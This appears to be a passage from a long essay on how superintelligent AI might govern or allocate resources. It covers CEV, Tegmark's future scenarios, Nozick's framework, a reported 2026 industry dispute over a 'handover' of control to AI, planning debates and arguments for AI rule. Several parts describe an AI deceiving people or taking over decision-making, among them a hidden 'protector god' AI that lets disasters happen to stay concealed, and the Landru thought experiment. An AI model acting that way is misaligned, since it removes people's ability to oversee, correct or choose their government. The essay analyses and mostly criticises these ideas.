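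Yudkowsky's idea of first aid gives a better defence of CEV. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree, and nobody calls this tyranny, because she can't answer and the danger is real. If humanity were about to destroy itself, an AI that acted on a well-founded guess about its wishes would have a similar excuse. But the excuse lasts only while the patient can't answer, and billions of people already can. CEV needs a point at which people's actual decisions replace forecasts of what they would want, and in Yudkowsky's design the forecasts determine when that point has come.

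A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue a complicated goal. That condition addresses the risk of the AI forecasting wrongly, but not the objection about authority, which applies even if the forecast is perfect.

### Three groups and three projects

A perfect forecaster would also have to combine people's wishes. Suppose that after every correction for ignorance and haste, humanity still divides into three equal groups over whether to use a newly reachable planet for a nature reserve (A), cities (B) or an enormous telescope (C). The first group ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

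The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The three hospital sites formed a similar cycle, in which whoever ordered the votes could pick the winner. The problem is worse here because the groups are also equal in size.

No rule that treats all groups alike and all projects alike can pick a single winner from these rankings alone. Suppose the projects are renamed so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. The first group now has the second's old ranking, the second has the third's, and the third has the first's. Since the same three rankings remain, a rule that treats groups alike must pick the same letter as before. But a rule that treats projects alike must pick the old winner's new letter, which is different. Any rule that picks a single winner must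 therefore favour a group or a project, draw lots, or use information beyond the rankings.

Yudkowsky would use more information, since CEV takes account of how strongly people feel. Suppose each group scores the projects from 0 to 10. The first gives A 10, B 9 and C 0. The second gives B 10, C 5 and A 0, and the third gives C 10, A 5 and B 0. B then wins with 19 points, against 15 each for A and C. But suppose the AI finds that members of the third group feel everything twice as intensely as other people, and doubles their scores. C now wins with 25 points, ahead of A with 20 and B with 19. The AI might be able to measure how intensely people feel, but it could not discover by measuring whether people who feel more intensely should get more of a say.

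The AI could also conclude that humanity has no shared wish here and build nothing, which is roughly what Yudkowsky intended. But leaving the planet empty is also an outcome, and all three groups might like it least. At the start, the programmers would have to choose between inaction, a lottery and a weighting of feelings. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

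### Tegmark's scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark focused more on which arrangements people would like to live under than on how to combine their wishes. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, he described a dozen possible futures, some of them dreadful, and invited readers to compare them. Four of the more attractive ones differ widely in how much say people have.

In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, a single superintelligence openly runs the world. It divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as scholarship, religion or pleasure, and people can move between them. Local rules vary, but the AI enforces some rules everywhere, including a ban on weapons. Most people are content, but those who want to shape their own society have no way to.

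In the "protector god" scenario, a hidden AI steers events to make people happier while letting them feel that they control their own fate. Many people doubt that it exists, and to stay hidden, it has to let some preventable disasters happen. The AI resembles Asimov's Machines, and its secrecy contradicts the assumption that a well-meaning AI doesn't deceive people. Residents could hold elections every year without ever voting on the AI that rules them.

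Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" relies on property rights. Humans, superintelligent machines and people who have merged with machines live side by side, though some zones are for humans only. The machines become vastly richer than the humans, whose safety depends on the machines continuing to respect human ownership of land. In the "egalitarian utopia", people abolish private property, share designs freely and have robots make what they need. Humans remain in control, but this future has no superintelligence. Tegmark doubted this arrangement would last, because sooner or later someone might build one.

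### Many communities with free exit

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses. He proposed a libertarian framework in which people could found any community they liked, as long as nobody had to join or stay. The communities themselves wouldn't have to be libertarian, so one could abolish money and another could require daily prayer. A minimal state would protect people from violence and enforce their right to leave.

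Nozick supported this with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world to live in, and everyone in it can create another and move there. A world lasts only if none of its members would prefer another they could actually have. He concluded that members would get roughly what they were worth to one another. A world that offered a talented doctor too little would lose her to another world, and one that gave a member more than he contributed would be better off without him.

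This reasoning works less well in a society where machines do everything better than people. The doctor can bargain because her neighbours need her. If an AI treats them, they may miss her company when she leaves, but they won't offer better terms of membership to keep her medical skills. If somewhere else took her in, free exit would still protect her from a community she hated, as it protects dissenting habitats in the Culture.

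Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, revives Nozick's framework for a world with advanced AI and asks what could destroy it. He classifies futures by how well communities preserve their own cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. With strong cultures and open borders, many ways of life can flourish. With strong cultures and closed borders, people are trapped where they were born. With weak cultures and open borders, AI-made propaganda can help a single culture spread everywhere. With weak cultures and closed borders, cultures decay with no outside influence to revive them.

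In a section he contributed, Aaron Aggarwal writes that measures against one of these dangers can bring on another. A monastery that lets in every AI-made advertisement may not survive as a monastery, but if it filters them all out, its novices may never learn that they could live differently. Ramsahoye adds that a state might eventually use an AI to produce members who share the state's values from the start. Its borders could then stay open for centuries without anyone leaving, and this would show very little about whether people were free.

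Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation to keep the framework stable. It would guarantee exit and entry, let dissatisfied groups found new communities, and contain cultures that try to take over others. It might also intervene, without violence, in communities that imprison their members. A "moral parliament" of AI representatives, each arguing for one culture, could help settle disputes. This is much more government than Nozick wanted. The federation would have to decide when missionary work counts as a takeover and when a filter counts as imprisonment. If AI delegates draft the compromises, the communities could also end up like voters who see only the AI's shortlist.

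### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, uses the term "viatopia" for an intermediate state from which humanity has a good chance of reaching an excellent future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He avoids describing a final society. In the wording that Ramsahoye quotes, viatopia should be a state "where many different moral points of view can flourish".

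Viatopia and CEV are both meant to avoid making today's mistakes permanent, but viatopia would leave the rethinking to living people, which avoids the objection about predicted choices. It leaves open the urgent questions of who would run the courts and stop wars in the meantime. A ruler meant to be temporary may be hard to remove if it is much more intelligent than everyone else.

The table compares these designs. Where an author says little about voting, it gives what the design implies.

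| Design | Who sets the goals | Who carries them out | What people vote on | Whether they can leave or revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | Humanity's predicted wishes, combined by a rule that programmers first choose | The AI | Nothing at first, perhaps everything later | Programmers can stop it before launch; afterwards it ends only if predicted wishes oppose it |
| Benevolent dictator | The AI | The AI | At most, local matters | They can change sector but not ruler |
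| Protector god | The AI, secretly | The AI and people it influences | Ordinary public questions | No, because they don't know it rules |
| Egalitarian utopia | People | People and robots | All public questions | Yes, through politics |
| Libertarian utopia | Property owners, human or machine | The owners | Little beyond their own zone | They can live in a human zone but can't restrain the machines |
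| Nozick's framework | Each community | Each community, with a minimal state protecting exit | Whatever their community allows | They can leave a community but not the framework |
| Ramsahoye's version | Communities, within federal limits | Communities and a federation, with AI delegates | Community and federal questions | They can leave or found a new community |
| Viatopia | Left open | Left open | Left open | The direction should stay open to change |

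Of the four Tegmark scenarios, only the one without a superintelligence clearly lets people change the whole system. In Nozick's and Ramsahoye's frameworks, people can move more easily than they can change the rules that apply everywhere.

### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees had come to share the view that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. She cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. According to Mills, the reasoning is that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving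 cars are safer.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei responded the same day with a long post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, even if it were true. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

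Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). The report and the denial can both be right, because Amodei described his own view, while Mills mostly described the views of Amodei's employees, though she also cited his past remarks. In one essay, Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources based on what they thought made sense to reward in humans, perhaps using rules derived from human values. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

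Rival executives had already spoken up for human control, without naming Anthropic. On 22 November, according to The Straits Times, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control. Amodei answered that some AI chiefs repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

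OpenAI became more specific five days later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Developers would set them partly by measuring how well a model predicts text, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. This is a stronger commitment than a general statement in favour of human agency, but limiting an AI's capabilities doesn't establish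 which decisions it may make.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the industry is drifting towards a handover to AI that few people in it have defended. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable, not because they agree that it would be good. If he is right, even sincere statements from executives offer limited reassurance, since competition could produce an outcome none of them wants.

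The blogger thezvi argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the companies have no workable alternative to a handover. He accepts that Amodei's denial matches his earlier statements, but doubts that anyone knows how democratic control of superintelligence would work. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that people stay in control and trustworthy systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. As thezvi points out, this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Not building superintelligence is the only plan thezvi knows of that avoids a handover or something at least as bad.

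Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all. It notes that Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values, but that the company decided what to do with their answers. Amodei told CBS that he was open to oversight by a group of democratic governments, which would go further than consulting the public. He said this would take years, however, and his company expects superintelligence before most legislatures would have such oversight in place.

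### An AI that sets hospital priorities

Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs and AI that completes tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first and has mixed views on the second. The distinction is clear for a car, which goes where its passenger asks, but less clear for an AI that decides which patients a public hospital treats first. In a February interview with The New York Times, quoted by Mills, Amodei said that people will want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Ordering a hospital queue can be life-critical, but it also divides a public service among citizens who all want it, which is much of what governments do.

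Suppose a heart operation takes five hours of surgery and adds an average of five years to the patient's life, while a hip replacement takes two hours and gives the patient ten years without severe pain. An hour of surgery yields one extra year of life if spent on hearts, or five years without severe pain if spent on hips. Hips should come first if a year without severe pain is worth more than a fifth of a year of life, and hearts should if it is worth less. Until robots can operate on everyone at once, the hospital needs an exchange rate between years of life and years without severe pain. An AI could estimate the hours and years better than any surgeon, and could find out what rate each local resident would choose, but they would not all choose the same one.

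If an elected health board sets the rate and the AI draws up the schedule, the AI is completing a task. But if the board tells it only to do the most good, the AI has to set the rate itself and is therefore governing, even though its software and job title are the same. Amodei's distinction is thus more useful for asking who sets the aims than for sorting jobs. Read this way, his two statements are compatible, because the AI can handle the medicine while the public keeps control of the priorities.

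No board could foresee every question, however, such as whether the parent of a small child should go ahead of someone who lives alone, or whether a patient who missed two appointments loses her place. The AI would settle thousands of such details, and together they could matter more than the rate the board chose. People would still govern the queue if a patients' group could find the rule that put someone at the back, challenge it before a body with the power to change it, and win even when the AI advised against the change. Such a change would lead to more deaths if the AI's advice was right.

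Amodei wrote that no single decision-maker should settle such hard cases, and that society, governments, companies and consumers will each decide some of them. A hospital's exchange rate could then become a default setting in a company's scheduling software. The health board would have the authority to change that setting but might never have looked at it.

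## Allocating goods when human labour is not needed

Patients wait for heart and hip operations because surgeons have too few hours, and enough robot surgeons would end the queue. More robots would not end other shortages. Machines could dig new lakes, but they could not duplicate the one beside the town where someone grew up. They also could not produce more positional goods, such as first place in a race or the best view in town, whose value depends on other people not having them. Human attention would stay scarce too. A singer can have dinner with only one table of admirers at a time, and a copy of her would not satisfy an admirer who wants her own company.

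Even energy runs short at a large enough scale. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from the Sun as people now use, but a society that doubled its energy use every year would need all of it in about 13 years. Long-term projects can also conflict even when there are enough resources for each, since people who keep a planet as a nature reserve can't also cover it with cities.

A post-scarcity society would still have to decide what to make and who gets the goods that are still scarce. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, citizens barter for concert seats and leave most other such decisions to machines. Economists have argued for a century over whether any planner could make these decisions without a market, though they were mostly thinking of goods such as steel and bread.

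### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument in 1920 by claiming that a socialist state that abolished money and private ownership of factories could not tell a sensible production plan from a wasteful one. A farmer living alone can weigh hunting against keeping cattle because he can see every step of both, but a railway planner can't do this because steel and timber have thousands of other uses. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) quotes his prediction that such an economy would be "groping in the dark".

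In *How to Make a Pencil*, on ZNetwork, the social theorist Aaron Benanav gives the example of a factory manager choosing between two kinds of graphite, one at 35 cents a pound and the other at 37. If both work, he buys the cheaper one and leaves the other for someone who needs it more, without knowing who that is. Mises thought planners without market prices would have nothing to replace the manager's price catalogue.

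In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for graphite, raise it if factories asked for more than the mines supplied, and lower it if graphite piled up. Thirty years later he thought this method was old-fashioned, because a computer could solve the equations for prices in less than a second. He described the market as a slow computing device whose price swings enrich some people and impoverish others before prices settle.

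Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that nobody could give the planner the data. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to leave half empty. Official statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality. A market can use it without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

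Economists disagree about who won the debate. Cottrell and Cockshott write that, in the usual post-war account, Lange won by showing that planners could imitate a market. The economist Don Lavoie later argued that the two sides had been addressing different problems. Lange was looking for the right prices in an unchanging economy, while Mises and Hayek were concerned with one in which techniques and tastes kept changing. In Lavoie's account, the difficulty was that planners couldn't write down the equations, not that they had too many to solve.

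### What a superintelligence could calculate

Cottrell and Cockshott believed that by 1993 computers could already do the arithmetic needed to plan an economy. They considered an economy with 10 million products, an estimate for the Soviet Union, and asked how long it would take to calculate the total output needed to supply a given list of final goods, including indirect needs such as the steel for the machines that make steel. The standard method would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years, and repeated approximation would have taken about three years. But most products have few direct inputs, perhaps a hundred each, so a program can skip nearly all the possible pairings of product and input. That reduced the time to 17 minutes.

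Size alone is therefore no longer a reason to reject planning. But Cottrell and Cockshott wanted to measure costs in hours of human labour, which would not work in a fully automated economy. Suppose a loaf takes 0.1 hours of baking and half a kilogram of flour, and a kilogram of flour takes 0.2 hours to produce. The loaf costs 0.2 hours of labour. If machines do the milling and baking, and also build the machines, both the loaf and a house by a lake cost zero hours. The planner could still calculate how much flour to produce, but would need another way to measure scarcity.

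Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the data would have to assign each scarce resource a number reflecting its other possible uses. In this sense, the subtitle of Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, "Even superintelligence needs a price", is right, but the price could be a number in the AI's memory that nobody pays.

Hayek's point about local knowledge is harder to dismiss, although AI is weakening it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that machine learning turns local people's knowledge into data that a head office can copy. A shopkeeper once knew better than an executive at head office which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find this out from checkout data.

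In one model of a café chain, either the local manager or headquarters could own a café. A manager who owns it has something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail, which gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. As long as only she can hold that knowledge, she should own the café. Once AI can transfer it, the gains from running all the cafés together may matter more. In the model, central ownership is certainly better if running them together multiplies the value of her extra effort by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the fraction of that value she could obtain alone. If she could obtain a fifth of it, running the cafés together would have to add more than 60%.

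The model's argument for local control is that it motivates a human manager to learn, which no longer applies when machines do the learning. An AI might still let the machine in each café make its own decisions because conditions change quickly, but the neighbours would have no more say than if a head office decided.

The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek, arguing that planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and held by people who acquired it through their work (quoted from The Wall Street Journal in DBx, 2026). DBx, writing on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The company's argument is a good one about the economy of 2026, but it applies less to an economy in which people have stopped working, since they would no longer acquire that kind of knowledge.

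Simulations can't easily settle the matter, because the programmer has to decide what the planner knows. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two simulated markets in an artificial economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average score for harms such as unmet need and inequality was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market. But Fernández Salguero had given the planner the table showing which industries need which inputs, while the market's firms made no use of it, and about 41% of the sectors in a typical run had no firm. He concluded that the result did not show planning to be superior. In 1945, Hayek had criticised economists for assuming that someone would give the planner the data.

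### Knowledge that appears only when people choose

A superintelligence with sensors in every warehouse might know exactly how much graphite there is and still not know what people want. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as saying that markets help produce new information as well as process existing information. Some information about what people want doesn't exist until they choose. For example, a student might become attached to nursing only by taking it up.

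In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), the economist James Buchanan argued that people form their preferences by choosing, rather than bringing a finished list to the market. Even an all-knowing designer therefore couldn't reproduce the results of free exchange, because the preferences behind them don't exist until people trade. He thought the only way to deny this was to deny free will.

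That claim is too strong. Parents often predict which ice cream a child will pick before the child has thought about it, and the child still picks freely. But a weaker version of Buchanan's point holds even if the AI predicts very well. If an AI always delivered what it expected people to want, they would try fewer unfamiliar things and acquire fewer new tastes. The AI would then increasingly be predicting tastes that its own deliveries had created.

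There is a reason to let people choose what they consume even if machines plan all production. Each person then needs a budget to choose among scarce goods.

### Sharing a lake house and a theatre box

Suppose Ana and Ben must share a year's use of a lake house and a year's use of a theatre box. Out of 100 points, Ana gives the house 80 and the box 20, while Ben gives them 60 and 40. Each receives one credit, and an AI looks for prices at which together they buy exactly one year of each. Those prices are 1.2 credits for the house and 0.8 for the box.

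At those prices, Ana gets about 67 points per credit from the house and 25 from the box, so she spends her whole credit on ten months at the house. Ben gets 50 points per credit from either, so he is content to spend 0.2 credits on the remaining two months and 0.8 on the box.

Neither Ana nor Ben prefers the other's share. Ana values hers at about 67 points and Ben's at 33, while Ben values both at 50. Splitting everything in half would have given each of them 50, so the credits help Ana without making Ben worse off. A planner who wanted the highest total would give Ana the whole house and Ben only the box, for 120 points instead of about 117. Ben would then have 40 points and would prefer Ana's house, which he values at 60.

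Equal budgets also avoid having to compare how intensely people feel. If Ben felt everything twice as strongly, his points would be 120 and 80, but he would buy the same things with his one credit. A planner who maximised total points would give him both the house and the box.

But Ben could gain by lying. If he claimed to value the house at 75 and the box at 25, the prices would become 1.5 and 0.5, and he would get four months at the lake, while Ana would lose two months. With thousands of buyers, though, one person's exaggeration would barely change the prices.

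The credits determine who uses the house, but not whether the lake should have houses. A swimmer who prefers an empty shore could offer her credits to keep builders away, but everyone else would enjoy the shore whether or not they had contributed, so each swimmer has a reason to wait for others to contribute. People who are not yet born cannot contribute because they have no credits.

### Plans with more than one aim

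Suppose the town asks an AI for plans. The first has 40 houses and leaves 2 kilometres of shore wild, the second has 20 houses and leaves 5, and the third has 15 houses and leaves 4. The AI can discard the third plan, because the second has more houses and more wild shore. It can't choose between the first two without knowing whether 20 extra houses are worth losing 3 kilometres of wild shore, and the residents disagree about that.

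Benanav argues against purely computerised planning because most important economic decisions involve goals that no common unit can measure. People want fairness, good work and a healthy environment as well as cheap goods, and he asks what the natural unit of justice would be. An algorithm can remove the wasteful plans, but people have to choose among the rest by an agreed procedure, which he calls a protocol. It might be a vote, an auction or even a game with rules about who may play.

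Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo*, extends the criticism to socialists who would replace the pursuit of profit with the pursuit of maximum output, because they would still run society by a single measure. He argues that no society can fully pursue all its aims at once, but that people could negotiate the trade-offs through political debate and change them as their values changed.

Lange had come close to the same conclusion. He thought present prices could not guide long-term investment, because investment changes what people want. He noted that the television industry created the demand for television sets. Planners therefore had to state a goal, such as the fastest growth in national income, before the computer could find the best way to reach it. Lange left that goal to economic policy, whereas Benanav wants everyone affected to take part in setting it.

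Cottrell and Cockshott suggested that a computer might not need a common unit to compare goods. A butterfly decides where to fly by balancing the energy it spends against the nectar it may find, without keeping accounts. An AI could balance houses against wild shore in the same way, but it would be choosing for residents who want different things, and its choice would favour some of them over others.

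Benanav takes his model for a protocol from the Viennese philosopher Otto Neurath, who proposed in 1925 that experts reduce the unlimited number of possible plans to a few typical examples, which people would discuss and vote on. The weakness of this model is that whoever picks the examples has much the same power as an AI that draws up a shortlist of hospital sites. The town by the lake would be safer if residents could add a plan of their own and have the AI work out its consequences.

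Benanav's later proposal, *Beyond capitalism* (2026), keeps markets but uses two currencies. People would buy consumer goods with credits and producers would use points, so nobody could use personal wealth to gain control of industry. Elected boards would direct investment in each sector and judge it by results such as cleaner energy and shorter working hours. In a fully automated economy, the boards would have no working hours to shorten and no workforce to consult, but they could still decide what to build.

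The Ideas Letter's *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* objects that Benanav treats investment decisions as revealing values people already hold, without explaining how living with the results would change those values. This is Buchanan's point about the market, applied to a socialist's proposal. A town may come to love its busy waterfront if it builds the 40 houses, or its herons if it leaves the shore wild, and either way it would think it had chosen correctly. A board could allow for this by building ten houses first and asking again five years later, though it could not easily remove those houses.

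### Income without wages

Ana and Ben's credits had no stated source. Most people today get their purchasing power from wages, which would largely disappear if machines did the work. The economist Pascual Restrepo modelled this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), in which computers can eventually do all the work that matters for growth. In his model, wages settle above zero, at the cost of the computing capacity that could do the same job. But output keeps growing as people add computers, so labour's share of income approaches zero. If 1,000 workers earn $50,000 each in an economy that produces $100 million, they receive half of it. If output then doubles five times while their wages stay the same, they receive less than 2%.

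Income not paid as wages would go to the owners of capital, and capital is less evenly spread than wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would let existing fortunes keep growing without workers sharing in the gains. They argue that preventing this would take a steep tax on capital, enforced across countries.

People without wages could receive an income in several ways, which would leave them different things to decide.

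| Source of income | What the recipient decides | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | What to buy | The government sets the amount and the taxes that pay for it |
| Dividend from publicly owned AI | What to buy and, through elections, how the public uses its AI | Managers run the AI, and the legislature sets the dividend |
| A personal share of computing capacity | What the computers work on, or whom to rent them to | The operators of the data centres set the terms of use |
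| Private capital | What to buy, what to invest in and, for large owners, what firms do | The law sets taxes and protects ownership |

A basic income is the simplest option, and would give Ana her credit. It lets people choose among the things on sale, but they influence what gets built only as customers. Public ownership also gives them a collective say over the machines themselves. Norway's government, for example, bars the country's oil fund from investing in tobacco companies. But each person has little influence on such a decision, and those on the losing side have to accept it.

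In 2024, Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of an AI model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate to cancer research. This would let people start projects without persuading a majority. Ten thousand amateur astronomers could pool their slices to design a telescope that no elected board would have approved, though they would still need land and metal to build it. People might sell their future slices for cash, and unless the law prevented this, computing capacity could become as concentrated as private capital.

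Private capital gives its owners the widest choice, but it can reduce everyone else's ability to buy scarce things. Suppose Ana still has one credit, while Ben has nine because he owns shares in the machines. The prices rise to six credits for the lake house and four for the theatre box. Ana's credit now buys two months at the lake and Ben takes the other ten, although both value the house as much as before. Food might cost Ana almost nothing, and her basic income could buy more of nearly everything each year but less time at the lake.

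### When sharing becomes cheap

Bostrom and colleagues proposed several principles for dividing the wealth of an automated economy. Under the principle they call universal benefit, fairness requires that everyone share the gains from superintelligence because everyone would share the danger of creating it, even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Another principle, continuity, asks for a transition that doesn't concentrate wealth and power more than necessary or reshuffle them at random.

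They also argue that a much richer world could easily afford to be generous. Paying each of the world's 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion, several times what the world produced in 2017. But if the world economy grew to around $6 quadrillion, the same payment would take only 5% of output. Reaching that size would take roughly six doublings, making the economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, depending on how one compares prices between countries. A basic income would then need much lower taxes than it would today, and nobody would worry that it discouraged people from working.

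At that level of wealth, giving a little rather than nothing matters far more than giving a lot rather than a little. A rich enough state could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its output. Bostrom and colleagues call this principle "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It applies to any aim that people oppose only because of its cost, including animal welfare. A planner who cared only slightly about animals might permit factory farming in a poor society but would ban it in a rich enough one.

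The argument holds for food, medicine and entertainment, since a person who has plenty gains little from more, but not for the lake, because six doublings of the economy would not lengthen the shore. The argument could also fail if people were easy to copy. Bostrom and colleagues expect some digital minds may deserve the same consideration as humans, and their numbers could grow very fast. If the population doubled ten times and each person still received the same payment, the bill would rise from 5% of output to about 51 times output. They suggest anyone who creates a new mind might first have to set aside enough money to support it.

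Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives, so a wide distribution of power suits them better than a gamble. But Bostrom and colleagues also note that a generous future could result either from many people each keeping some influence or from one extremely powerful actor happening to be generous. The girl in Azerbaijan might receive the same $40,000 either way, but if it came from a single actor, she would have no say in how the other 95% of the world's output was used.

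## Whether better judgment gives an AI the right to rule

A defender of AI rule would ask what the girl in Azerbaijan loses by having no say. If the single actor who sends her money is an AI that spends the rest of the world's output better than any parliament would, giving her a say would probably make things worse for her and everyone else.

Plato wanted philosophers to rule for much the same reason. Political theorists call such a system an epistocracy, rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions. Its critics could always reply, as the political scientist Robert Dahl did, that no identifiable group of people had ever shown the competence the job required. Rost points out that a superintelligence might meet the standard of knowledge that Dahl thought no human could meet. Critics would then need a reason to reject even a competent ruler.

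### The case from results

The simplest argument for AI rule is that government is a tool, so people should choose whichever form of government produces the best results. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism. If an AI governs better than elected politicians, an instrumentalist's only reason to keep the politicians is the trouble of changing over.

The philosopher Jason Brennan adds that people have a right to competent government. If jurors slept through a murder trial, or convicted the defendant because they disliked his religion, nobody would think he had to accept the verdict. Voters also decide matters of life and liberty for other people, and many know little about what they are deciding. Brennan would therefore let only sufficiently competent citizens vote. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he concedes that this would not be perfectly just, but argues that universal suffrage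 is more unjust in itself and probably leads to less just results.

Brennan's argument does not by itself justify AI rule. A defendant has a right to a competent jury, but not to the best jury in the world, so voters who passed Brennan's test would wrong nobody merely because a machine could do better. A defender of AI rule could answer that standards of competence rise as better alternatives become available, since a surgeon who operated today the way a good surgeon did in 1950 would be negligent.

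Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that humans fall short by any standard. Most people can repeat only five to nine unrelated numbers they have just heard, yet a government has to deal with some 196 countries with different economies, religions and politics. A US president, unlike a school-bus driver, does not have to pass a competence test. Bartlett also thinks that psychologically normal people enjoy political conflict, because belonging to a side gives them an identity and elections entertain them like a sport. An AI would not enjoy such conflict, and it would learn faster. Hardly any drivers learn from another driver's fatal mistake, whereas a network of self-driving cars can pass the lesson to every car.

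He lists presidents' IQs, from 91 for George W. Bush to 182 for Bill Clinton, and credits the Lovenstein Institute, which does not exist. The figures come from a 2001 internet hoax. His argument doesn't depend on them, since even a president with an IQ of 182 couldn't keep 196 countries in mind. A more serious weakness is that he declines to discuss what makes a government good. He calls it intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective, but two governments could both fit that description and still disagree about where to build a hospital.

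Bartlett also compares the AI with a single human mind, although a democracy combines the judgments of millions of people. If 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance of picking the better of two policies, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will pick it about 98% of the time. If each voter's chance is 49%, that falls to about 2%. Voters who have all read the same misleading headline also don't make their mistakes independently. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, allows for the wisdom of crowds by defining AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, "individually or collectively".

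### Experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims: political decisions can be better or worse by a standard independent of how people reached them, some people know that standard better than others do, and those people should therefore have more power. Estlund accepts the first two claims but thinks that inferring the third from them is a mistake, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a dentist knows better than her neighbour why he should give up toffee, but that doesn't give her the right to take it from him.

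The neighbour can manage his own toffee, but a town can have only one flood wall, so someone has to make a decision that binds everybody. It seems perverse to keep that job from whoever would do it best. Estlund answers that anyone who forces decisions on others must be able to justify this in terms that every reasonable person could accept. A reasonable person could suspect the experts of a shared bias. If most people who pass Brennan's test are well-off graduates, a cleaner might doubt that they understand her life, even if she can't name the mistake they are making. Estlund calls this the demographic objection.

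Defenders of epistocracy have replied in two ways. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection, and that the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions when applied to the others. Other philosophers think the objection proves too much. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, argues that its reasoning applies beyond epistocracy. Ordinary electorates are also skewed, since old people vote more than young people. Mulligan argues that Estlund's appeal to reasons everyone could accept would rule out democracy and every other plausible system, and that philosophers need a better definition of a reasonable objection.

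Although an AI has no social class or pension to protect, particular people built and trained it, and the cleaner might suspect that it had absorbed their outlook. We are assuming that it means well, but she would need evidence, and decades of good government could ease her suspicion. Estlund's point about bosses would still apply, because it holds even if the expert is right.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that drafts laws using data about the whole population. Politicians routinely adopt its proposals. When one politician ignores Landru and causes harm, the outraged public votes in a referendum to let it make all future laws. Its laws are better than any parliament's, and they are the ones people would choose if they were fully informed. Slater thinks the citizens have still lost something, because they no longer authorise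 their laws, just as a perfect forecast of the bridge vote would not have authorised the bridge.

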